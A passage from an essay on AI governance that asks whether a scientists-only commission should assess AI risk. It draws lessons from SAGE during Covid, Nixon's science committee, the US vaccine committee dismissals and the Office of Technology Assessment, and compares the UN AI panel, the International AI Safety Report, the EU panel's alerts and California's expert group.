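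SAGE's modellers could see some hospital and testing figures before publication and could ask departments for more, whereas Independent SAGE worked mostly from published figures. But in the first weeks the government's data were poor. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March 2020, and that the scientists didn't advise a change because they didn't know how far the virus had spread. Whitty also preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that containment was over, since he didn't want Britain to be the first country to abandon it.

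Small errors in such data can matter a great deal. If COVID patients occupy 1/32 of the available hospital beds, they will fill all of them after five doublings. The government has 25 days to act if the number of patients doubles every five days, but only 15 if it doubles every three. Key advisers later admitted underestimating the speed of transmission, according to the BBC. Vallance told the inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections.

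Independent SAGE was more open than SAGE. It broadcast its meetings online and held regular public briefings, at which journalists could question its members. SAGE met in private. The government published the names of SAGE's participants only on 4 May, the day of Independent SAGE's first public meeting, and released minutes later that month. Other people had also been demanding publication, so it can't be credited to King's group alone.

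SAGE had far more influence than Independent SAGE. Vallance and Whitty briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and stood beside him at televised press conferences. Independent SAGE depended on ministers, journalists or members of Parliament choosing to listen. In July 2020 it urged the government to try to eliminate the virus from the country, but the government didn't adopt that aim.

SAGE's influence was limited, however. On 21 September 2020 it advised ministers to consider a short national lockdown (a "circuit breaker"). The day before, Johnson had heard from several scientists with different views, including Carl Heneghan and Sunetra Gupta of Oxford University, who opposed another lockdown. He chose milder measures, such as closing pubs at 10pm, and England went into a second lockdown on 5 November. Because some scientists disagreed with SAGE, Johnson could reject its advice without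 rejecting science. Publication of SAGE's minutes on 12 October let other people see the advice he had turned down, but it didn't change his mind. The leader of the opposition called for a circuit breaker the next day.

The Treasury sometimes didn't consult the government's science advisers. In August 2020 it subsidised restaurant meals to help the hospitality industry without asking Vallance or Whitty first.

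### What the Covid Inquiry found

Baroness Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Its second report blamed all four UK governments for a response that was often "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It accepted that lockdowns had saved lives, but held that they became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. The inquiry cited modelling which suggested that locking down on 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the actual date, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave, though that figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved.

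Hallett (2025), *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report*, criticises ministers for not giving SAGE clear objectives. A modeller can estimate how many people will need hospital treatment if schools stay open, but she can't say whether schools should stay open unless she is told if the aim is to minimise deaths, keep hospitals from overflowing or limit the damage to children's education.

Ministers made matters worse by repeatedly claiming to be "following the science", which implied that the evidence pointed to one policy and that scientists had chosen it. Whitty told the inquiry that he and Vallance had at first welcomed the government's interest in science but soon found the slogan a burden. It let ministers take credit for a successful policy but say they had done what the scientists told them if it failed. Ministers had used the Southwood report in a similar way, but Vallance and Whitty also appeared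 on television, which exposed them to the blame.

The inquiry wants a wider range of people to give advice, and it recommended recruiting experts to SAGE openly, as Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) notes. This should reduce the chairs' power over who attends. SAGE also had no economic counterpart that published its advice in the same way. The public could therefore see estimates of infections more easily than estimates of lost jobs or schooling, and adding epidemiologists to SAGE wouldn't have corrected that.

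Some critics think the inquiry was too gentle with the scientists. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, criticize it for not explaining why advisers accepted mistaken assumptions, such as that people would soon tire of restrictions. Heneghan had advised Johnson against a second lockdown, so he isn't neutral. But his question is fair, and Pym's summary partly supports him, since it records that SAGE's experts were themselves cautious about lockdown in the first wave.

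Giving SAGE binding power would therefore have had mixed results. SAGE might have brought in a lockdown in September 2020, more than six weeks before Johnson did. In early March 2020 it would probably have acted no sooner than he did, because its scientists hadn't yet recommended a lockdown.

### The President's Science Advisory Committee

President Eisenhower established the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in the White House in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The committee grew out of a lower-ranking one that had been chaired by Isidor Rabi, one of the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. PSAC had fewer than 20 members at a time, nearly all part-time scientists and engineers from universities and industry. They could examine almost any question that involved science. Their chairman was usually the president's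 full-time science adviser, so he could take their conclusions directly to the president.

At first, presidents often took the committee's advice. It supported putting the space programme under a civilian agency, which became NASA, and helped Eisenhower judge whether inspectors could detect Soviet nuclear tests. Its 1963 report on pesticides backed many of the concerns Rachel Carson had raised in *Silent Spring*, although the chemical industry and parts of the Department of Agriculture had attacked her. The historian Zuoyue Wang argues in *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008) that the committee was most useful when it told presidents what technology couldn't do. Government departments and their contractors rarely had a reason to say that an expensive project wouldn't work.

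Presidents welcomed such advice less once they had committed to a project. In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. Several former science advisers and committee members, including Herbert York, opposed it before Congress, arguing that an attacker could cheaply overwhelm or deceive it. Safeguard survived in the Senate by one vote.

The dispute over a supersonic airliner was more awkward, because it involved a serving member. In 1969 the physicist Richard Garwin led a White House review of the project, which recommended that the government stop funding it, partly because of its cost and noise. The administration kept the report secret and continued to ask Congress for money. In 1970 Garwin testified against the airliner as a private citizen, without revealing what the report said. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, and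 the report came out that August after campaigners sued for it.

A president will hesitate to share secrets or doubts with an adviser who may later testify against him. But if advisers never speak publicly, the president can withhold their report and let Congress believe that the experts agree with him. Garwin tried to keep his public statements separate from his advising by drawing only on public information. Nixon's staff still saw him as disloyal, and many of them came to regard the whole committee as a nuisance.

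After Nixon's re-election, the committee's members offered their resignations, as appointees customarily did at the start of a new term. In January 1973 he accepted them and named no replacements. He also abolished the White House science office and gave the job of science adviser to the director of the National Science Foundation, who had much less access to him. He probably had reasons besides the disputes over missiles and the airliner. He wanted a smaller White House staff and distrusted universities, where opposition to the Vietnam War was strong.

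Congress responded to the loss of independent advice in the White House by passing a law in 1976 that created a new science office there. By then Congress also had its own Office of Technology Assessment. But the 1976 law still allowed a later president to choose a science adviser who agreed with him, or to meet with the adviser only rarely.

### The dismissal of the American vaccine advisers

Nixon's committee disappeared because its only power was the president's willingness to listen. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices was more firmly established. Since 1964 it has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines, and federal and state laws now tie insurance cover and other benefits to its recommendations. Most voting members are doctors and scientists from outside government, and at least one seat is for someone who can speak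 for consumers. Federal officials attend but normally don't vote. Its membership makes it one of the closest real examples of a scientists-only commission.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed and replaced all 17 members of the vaccine committee in June 2025. He called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", although its members had published detailed declarations of their interests (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). According to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, from the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, which opposed the change, the new members were selected in about two days, without the usual outreach or vetting.

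Many of the replacements were scientists. Robert Malone had worked on early mRNA research, and Retsef Levi is a professor of operations management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Judge Brian Murphy accepted that many members had extensive expertise in their own fields. But *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026) reports that he found only six of the 15 then serving seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines, even on a generous reading. Reserving every seat for scientists would therefore have let in many of the people critics most wanted to keep out, so an AI commission would need a narrower rule.

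*HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, in The Defender, quotes Levi objecting to the ruling and asking how a judge could be qualified to assess the members' expertise. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, a vaccine-critical group that Kennedy used to lead. Murphy was applying the committee's own charter, which requires knowledge of immunisation or vaccine research. Judges often have to decide whether someone meets a written qualification, though they shouldn't decide which immunologist is right about an antibody.

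The new committee voted to weaken the recommendation that newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine, among other changes. In January 2026 the administration bypassed even this committee and cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children. The government argued in court that Kennedy could act without the committee's vote because it was a "purely advisory entity". Murphy blocked the cut and 13 of the appointments, and also suspended the committee's votes. The government appealed only the ruling on the appointments.

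The appeal has some chance of success. At the October hearing, Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy's order didn't explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, according to Cyprus Mail. Malone and Malone also point out in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that Kennedy wasn't the first to replace a whole scientific committee. In 2021 President Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed the members of two, and a court rejected a claim that their successors were unbalanced. Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees, so he has a personal interest in the comparison. The EPA also invited nominations and took months to fill the seats. Still, the precedent makes it harder to argue that only one party treats scientific advisers as political appointees.

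No decision on the appeal had emerged by mid-November 2026. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* reports that the government called for new nominees on 30 October and that the committee has cancelled three meetings. Its next meeting is due on 24–26 February 2027. Government lawyers say they expect a new legal challenge to anyone Kennedy appoints. According to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, experts interviewed by the Guardian reply that nothing stops him from appointing members by the proper procedure.

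The delay has affected patients. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration approved a new Moderna flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Because the committee hasn't recommended it, most private insurers don't have to cover it, and one 63-year-old man with asthma had to pay $40. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, covers it anyway. Older flu vaccines still have a standing recommendation.

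A short delay in the vote can cause a much longer delay in cover. After a vaccine is recommended, insurers generally have at least a year, and then until their next annual plan starts, to begin covering it. According to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*, a recommendation must come by December 2026 to make cover compulsory from January 2028. A recommendation a month later would delay compulsory cover until January 2029. If the committee doesn't vote until its February meeting, people with such plans may wait until 2029 for guaranteed cover, though insurers can choose to pay sooner.

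By March 2026 about 30 states, counting the District of Columbia, had announced that they would follow the childhood vaccine recommendations of the American Academy of Pediatrics, a doctors' association, instead of the CDC's, according to Mediafax's *Modificările programului de vaccinare din SUA au fost blocate de instanță*. Like Independent SAGE, the academy gave its advice from outside government, but it had much more influence because state governments had the power to act on that advice and chose to do so. The drawback for patients was that the recommended vaccines could now depend on where a child lived. Meanwhile, parents' trust in the CDC's vaccine information had fallen to its lowest level since the pandemic began.

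### How much protection secure jobs would give

The vaccine case is the strongest of these arguments for protecting scientists from politicians. If a law had prevented Kennedy from dismissing the vaccine committee's members without good reason, he would have had to argue with them or overrule them openly. But after *Slaughter*, Congress might not be able to give such protection to a committee whose recommendations bind insurers.

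Secure jobs would only slow down a determined minister, however. Suppose 17 members serve four-year terms that end at evenly spaced times. A minister who replaces each departing member appoints about 4.25 people a year and reaches a majority of nine in a little over two years. With eight-year terms, this would take about 4.2 years, slightly longer than one presidential term. Longer terms would also protect bad appointments. If Kennedy's choices had been secure for eight years, his successor would also have needed about 4.2 years to replace most of them.

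Job security would not have helped much with BSE either, because nobody dismissed Southwood or his colleagues. They gave a cautious answer to a question they couldn't settle, and ministers repeated only the reassuring part. SAGE's scientists also kept their posts, but they had poor data and no clear objectives. In both cases the committee needed ministers and officials who could understand the advice and would admit how uncertain it was.

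Nixon's advisers might have kept their posts if Congress had given them fixed terms. But Nixon could still have cut their staff, stopped inviting them to meetings and asked for money for the airliner without showing anyone Garwin's report.

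## The expert bodies that already assess AI

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes its own reports without needing any government's approval. By contrast, Nixon could keep Richard Garwin's report on the supersonic airliner from Congress because the White House had commissioned it. The panel's 40 members, most of them scientists, serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. The panel can only advise, but it is probably the closest thing in AI to a scientists-only commission, and its first few months give some idea of how one would fare.

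### How the UN chose the members

The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, created the panel in August 2025. Under the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and reports once a year. Like the IPCC, it is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. It can't cover military uses of AI, such as using a model to choose targets.

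No more than two members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't join. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. António Guterres, the secretary-general, said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's digital office and two UN agencies had reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly, which voted on the list as a whole. Most of the members are scientists, but officials and governments chose them.

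The UN General Assembly had adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the appointments. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States against it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states didn't vote. Newsday reported that Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

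Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United States objected to the panel itself. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Replacing a few members with better scientists wouldn't have answered her, because she denied that the UN was entitled to do the job. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so the United States, which cast one of the two votes against the panel, is one of the governments whose cooperation it most needs.

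### Who got the seats

The panel isn't quite scientists-only. Its members, who are mostly researchers, elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March 2026. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. She has spent years reporting on how false information spreads online, which is one of the harms the panel has to assess, and she is used to explaining things to the public.

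A strict scientists-only rule would have excluded Ressa. It might also have excluded Qinghua Lu, an expert on AI engineering at CSIRO, the Australian government's research agency. But the rule would have admitted the employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The limit of two members per affiliation does little to reduce the industry's total share, since 20 companies with two employees each could fill all 40 seats.

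The limit on nationality also achieves less than it seems to. The members come from 37 countries and only two are American, but eight hold posts at American universities. They may bring different experiences, though they could also share many colleagues, methods and funders. They can therefore be more likely to make the same mistakes than the list of countries suggests.

### Why developing countries wanted a link to governments

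Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In June 2026 he wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc had wanted governments to have a limited say in the panel's administration and more influence over nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel governments might use to influence the panel.

Oweke argues that governments accept an institution as legitimate when it responds to their priorities and represents countries like theirs, and that scientists who are completely cut off from governments may produce findings nobody can use. For example, a health minister in Uganda might care less about whether a model can break into a well-defended network than about whether it mistranslates symptoms a patient describes in Luganda. If her government had a say in the panel's questions, she could ask for research on mistranslation, which a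 panel that sets its own agenda may never study.

The richer countries also had a good argument for independence, because governments have used their say over IPCC outlines and timetables to keep out awkward subjects and delay reports, and they might have done the same here. But rich countries probably had less to lose from independence, since researchers working there were likely to be well represented anyway. Oweke negotiated for one side, so he may present its case too favourably.

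The richer countries mostly got what they wanted. The secretary-general only had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and no council of governments supervises the panel. The negotiators couldn't agree on detailed rules of procedure, so they left the panel without any. At the IPCC, governments set the rules on conflicts of interest and on how to write and approve reports, but Bengio, Ressa and their colleagues had to create their own while writing their first report. After the February vote, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

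Although governments can't edit the panel's reports, the resolution allows the General Assembly to decide at a review in its 2027–28 session whether the panel should continue. That review comes before the members' terms end in February 2029. Members who want the panel to survive have some reason to avoid offending a majority of countries.

### The first report

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting and five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It could publish so quickly partly because it only had to summarise existing research and, unlike the IPCC, didn't need governments to agree on the wording.

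According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the panel found few methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems. It also found that most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Ressa summarised the conclusions for reporters: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed."

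The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) states in a disclaimer that the members had full discretion over its content and that none had to endorse every point.

This was a sensible way to write a first report quickly. When 40 people from 37 countries, some of them employed by AI companies, agree that nobody can guarantee control of the most advanced systems, it is hard to dismiss the claim as the opinion of a few alarmists. But someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% could both accept that claim, so it doesn't tell a minister whether to allow a particular model.

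Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the panel for smoothing over disagreement in this way. They want it to set out competing views with the evidence for each, and to explain how much agreement counts as consensus. The panel could do some of this without much delay. For example, each member could privately estimate a risk, and the report could print the highest, lowest and median estimates.

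Tucker and colleagues also think the report focuses too much on frontier models and catastrophic risks, which some of the panel's best-known members study, and too little on the harms AI already causes. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, in Tech Policy Press, similarly criticizes the panel for defining AI by what the systems can do and neglecting the people who build them. These critics may underrate the report's breadth, since its seven areas include human rights, education and child safety. But when no outsider sets the agenda, readers can't easily tell whether a subject comes first because it matters most or because the co-chair studies it.

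The panel can't obtain evidence that companies withhold. It warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel itself relies heavily on developers' figures for its claims about what AI can do. Independence from governments doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because only a government could force companies to hand over their results.

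The panel also went beyond reporting facts. It urged governments to cooperate more and invest in technical expertise, which few people would dispute. It also proposed a Global AI Fund, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It*. A fund needs money that governments could spend on other things, so proposing one comes close to prescribing policy. The members may have found it hard to describe such a serious problem without suggesting what to do about it.

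Governments can ignore these suggestions. By contrast, as Tucker and colleagues recall, an American government directive forced Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. They consider that intervention reckless because officials imposed and reversed it at their own discretion, without a process set out in law. But the directive took effect at once, while the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the panel's next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027.

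### Who checks the members' interests

The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain fund the panel, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor whose wealth comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the panel had named these donors without giving amounts or conditions, and had not published any member's declaration of interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence that anyone had influenced the report. They were hardly hostile to the idea of the panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory group that recommended creating it.

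A sharper accusation came in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The word "acknowledges" in the headline need not mean that the UN admitted wrongdoing. In its FAQ, the UN doesn't mention any particular conflict. It says only that members must disclose their interests, and maintains that this helps to keep their advice impartial.

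*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a later post on a personal blog, describes a more thorough UN procedure. It reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal (leaving a discussion because of a conflict of interest). Agreeing on remedies for conflicts in effect acknowledges that they exist, which is better than denying them. But the public can't judge whether the remedies were adequate without seeing what the members declared.

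Recusal is also hard to apply to this panel because it writes a single report about the whole industry. A scientist with money from Anthropic could easily stay out of a vote on one Anthropic model, but she might have to recuse herself from half of the report. Publishing the panel's declarations of interests would at least let readers take those interests into account. The European Medicines Agency does this with a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its authors' disclosures confidential and has a standing committee review them. The panel could copy either system without giving governments any control over its findings.

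### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio had already led a similar project with a closer link to governments. After the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Britain commissioned him to chair a review of the evidence on the safety of advanced AI, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

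Independent experts write the report. According to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, a secretariat recruits them and advises Bengio on whom to choose, but he decides. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate the members of an advisory panel, some of whom are government officials. The advisers read drafts and send technical comments, which the secretariat collates.

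If an official from a country with a large AI industry thinks a paragraph exaggerates the danger of her country's models, she can send Bengio a study that contradicts it, and he may change the paragraph if the study is good. At the IPCC, she could also refuse to approve the text until someone deleted the paragraph. Officials on this advisory panel can therefore correct mistakes and ask for more useful information, but they can't remove a true sentence because it embarrasses their government.

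This arrangement gives governments roughly the limited link that Oweke's bloc wanted at the UN, though most of the world's countries have no seat. It also depends heavily on its chair, Bengio, whom the British government picked. A country that distrusts Britain or disagrees with Bengio has little reason to feel bound by his conclusions.

The report's political effect so far seems modest. It was meant to inform the Paris AI summit of February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Britain had commissioned the report, so distrust of the science was presumably not its reason for refusing. A government can accept a scientific assessment and still reject the policy that other governments want to base on it.

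Bengio and his colleagues also decided that a yearly report was too slow, so they published two shorter updates in autumn 2025, before the second full report in February 2026. An advisory body with a small group of writers can evidently publish faster when it needs to.

Kahl raises a different concern, that Bengio serves on so many of these bodies. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the European Union's scientific panel, and advises the British and Canadian safety institutes. Kahl asks whether any institution has checked how these roles affect each other, because LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded, received a British grant of up to £697,756 from a programme he also advises. Kahl doesn't accuse him of anything improper, and a minister told the House of Lords that the programme's advisers don't select individual grants.

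The overlap also affects how much weight governments should give to agreement between the bodies. If the errors in three reports have a correlation of 0.5, the three are worth only 1.5 independent reports by the formula for panels, though a minister may count them as three separate confirmations. The true correlation is unknown, and Bengio is one of 40 members at the UN, but governments would still learn more from a second assessment if somebody else led it.

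### The EU panel and its alerts

The European Union's scientific panel can prompt a regulator to investigate a particular model, which neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report can do.

The European Commission (2025) selects up to 60 experts for the EU panel through an open call. Under its conflict-of-interest rules, it expects them to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, so the UN panel's members from Google DeepMind and Meta would not qualify. This independence makes the EU panel easier to trust when it accuses a company, but the panel also loses people who know how companies test their models before release.

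Much of the panel's work is helping officials. Its tasks include advising on which models carry "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones, whose failures could harm many people), developing ways to measure what models can do, and supporting national authorities that check products on the market (European Commission, 2025).

Its most unusual power is the "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act. For example, if AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra led the members to suspect that the model posed a concrete risk across the EU, they could alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The alert must include a contact at the company, the facts and the panel's reasons.

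The Commission then informs a board of representatives from the member states and may open an investigation. It can demand documents from the company and test the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If the company refuses, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

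The Act permits the Commission to use these powers after an alert but doesn't oblige it to restrict the model. Officials could decide that the evidence is weak, or ministers could privately urge them to avoid a trade dispute with Washington. A supporter of a scientists-only commission would therefore want the panel to make the final decision. But restricting a model involves judging how much risk Europeans should accept, and the Commission at least answers to an elected parliament that can dismiss it.

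Scientists with different values should find it easier to agree on an alert than on a ban. Under the decision rule for blocking a model, members who think a disaster would be 20 times as bad as a needless ban should support a ban only if the chance of danger is above 4.8%. If a needless investigation is a hundredth as bad as a needless ban, the threshold for an alert falls to about 0.05%. A member who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 25% would both vote for the alert but still disagree about the ban. This assumes that the investigation would catch the danger in time, and that the panel doesn't send so many alerts that officials stop reading them.

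Officials also have some control over how the panel works. According to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the members adopt their rules of procedure by a simple majority, but the secretariat must propose and agree to them. The rules must cover how the panel carries out its tasks and how it votes, including by a "silence procedure", in which a text usually passes unless someone objects before a deadline. The EU panel has less freedom to run itself than the UN panel, but it is more likely to get a dangerous model taken off the market.

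It is too early to judge the alerts by their results, because the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026.

### California's mixed group

In California, a smaller expert group influenced a law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and he asked the group to help the state find a better approach. Two of its three leaders were computer scientists, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The third, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was a former justice of the California Supreme Court who ran a foreign-policy institute.

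In June 2025 the group recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers, and that someone collect reports of serious incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the vetoed bill, used these ideas in a new bill, which Newsom signed that September. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.

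The group deserves only part of the credit. Wiener had wanted a law from the beginning and Newsom had invited the advice, so the two politicians who mattered most were already interested. The new bill also required less of the companies than the old one. But the group turned a general argument about AI risk into requirements that a legislature could enact, and a former judge, whom a scientists-only rule would have excluded, was well placed to help with that.

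The table compares the four bodies.

| Body | Members | Who appoints | Powers | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 people, mostly scientists, including some company staff and a journalist as co-chair | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Reports once a year; can't test models or demand data | Gave all UN members the same evidence before the Geneva meeting; the US still opposes the panel |
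| International AI Safety Report | Independent chair and writers, with some officials among the advisers | Britain chose the chair, who chooses the writers; countries and organisations nominate advisers | Reports only; advisers can comment but not veto | Informed the Paris summit, but Britain and the US didn't sign the declaration |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 experts independent of AI providers | European Commission | Advises officials; can send alerts that may lead to an investigation | Too early to judge |
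| California expert group | Led by two computer scientists and a former judge | State governor | Recommendations only | Helped shape the state's 2025 law on frontier models |

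## Designs that divide the work between scientists, officials and citizens

Under the EU's AI Act, scientists can warn officials about a model, but the officials decide how to respond. Governments have divided such work in other ways too, some of them long before AI. A supporter of a scientists-only commission would object that these arrangements cause delay, give someone a veto or weaken the scientists' findings, and some of these objections are right.

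### Separating the facts from the decision

Around 1980, American regulators were arguing over saccharin, formaldehyde insulation and other suspected causes of cancer. An industry group wanted a central panel of scientists to assess such risks for every agency. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on behalf of the American scientific academies, to study the problem.

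The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) recommended no radical change in who assessed risks. It found that the basic problem was incomplete data, which a new organisation wouldn't fix. The committee behind the report included a law professor, a trade union's safety expert and an employee of a chemical company, as well as toxicologists and doctors.

The committee wanted each agency to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. It recommended that an agency put its risk assessment in writing, have outside scientists review it, and publish it before making a decision, according to a later summary by one member, Warner North, in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993). Under such a rule, Nixon's White House couldn't have asked Congress for money for the supersonic airliner while keeping Garwin's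 review secret.

International food standards go further and give the two jobs to separate bodies. JECFA, a committee of scientists who serve as individuals, works out how much of an additive or drug residue a person can safely eat each day. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, where almost 190 governments have seats, then sets limits for food. Countries don't have to adopt these limits, but a country with stricter rules may have to justify them at the World Trade Organization.

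Ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, shows how slow this can be. JECFA proposed residue limits in 2004. China objected that its people eat more pig offal, where residues can be higher, and many Europeans didn't want any growth-promoting drugs in their meat. Codex adopted the limits in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67.

A supporter of a scientists-only commission could fairly say that governments took eight years to accept what the experts had told them at the start. But the experts' figure also depended on judgment, not just science. In a study of six men, the highest dose with no clear effect on the heart was 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. JECFA divided this by 50 and rounded down to set a daily limit of 1 microgram per kilogram. The factor of 50 allowed for unusually sensitive people and for the small size of the study. A more cautious committee could have divided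 by 100, and in 2009 the EU's food safety agency argued that six men were too few to support any limit.

### Choosing what to study

*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a later National Research Council committee, criticised the idea that scientists can finish an assessment and then hand a summary to the people who decide. It argued that an assessment can be accurate and still answer the wrong question. In Nevada, the federal government had spent years studying whether radioactive waste would leak from a planned store under Yucca Mountain. Many opponents were asking why Nevada, which had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear test site, should take everyone else's waste.

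The committee found that people make value judgments when they define the problem, choose which outcomes to consider and gather information. It therefore wanted officials and affected citizens to take part from the beginning, instead of commenting on the result.

Its example of a waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, is especially relevant to AI. The operators ran test burns to reduce uncertainty about the risk, but the tests increased the controversy. Some neighbours feared that by the time the tests were complete, so much money would have gone into the plant that the government couldn't refuse it, whatever the results. AI has the same problem if testers first see a model after its developer has spent billions of dollars on it. People who have tried to stop a half-built incinerator would probably consider the timing of a test part of its design, which a scientist might overlook.

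Consulting everybody takes time, though, and the committee acknowledged that concerns about practicality were legitimate. It also admitted that many of its examples had never been carefully evaluated, so the evidence that participation improves decisions was thin. But it didn't recommend elaborate consultation for every risk. Most people are happy to leave aircraft safety to experts, and they would probably feel the same about scoring the transcript of a simulated cyberattack. They have more reason to help choose which harms to test for, but letting them edit the results afterwards would add nothing.

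### Scientists under a political board

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so it wouldn't have to rely on the president's departments for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, controlled its board. Congressional committees asked for studies, and the board decided which ones to start. OTA's staff did the research with help from a panel of outsiders, which often included companies and campaigners. The panel could criticise a draft, but OTA didn't need its approval. The board decided whether to release the report, which usually set out several options without choosing one.

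Some of these reports affected the law. In 1983 OTA found no good evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress stopped most private employers from using them on job applicants.

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that OTA's experts stayed neutral for political reasons, not because of their scientific character. OTA worked for both parties and many competing committees, so taking sides would have made it enemies among the people who funded it. An adviser to a president has only one client, so he has more reason to tell the president what he wants to hear. If Bimber is right, a board with equal numbers from rival parties may do more to keep scientists neutral than a rule that excludes politicians.

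The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $22 million a year, closed in September 1995. Republicans had won both houses of Congress the previous November and promised to cut Congress's own spending. Critics complained that OTA's reports often took more than a year and arrived too late to be useful. Its neutrality may also have hurt it, because few members of Congress owed it enough to fight for it.

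Like OTA, a scientists-only commission would need money from a legislature, but it would have no legislators on its board to defend it. Supporters of exclusion might conclude from OTA that politicians will close a scientific body whenever it suits them, but excluding them from the board would not prevent this. The board's control over publication is a better reason to object to OTA's design. An AI version could address this by publishing each report automatically after 30 days, whether or not the board liked it.

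### Two chambers

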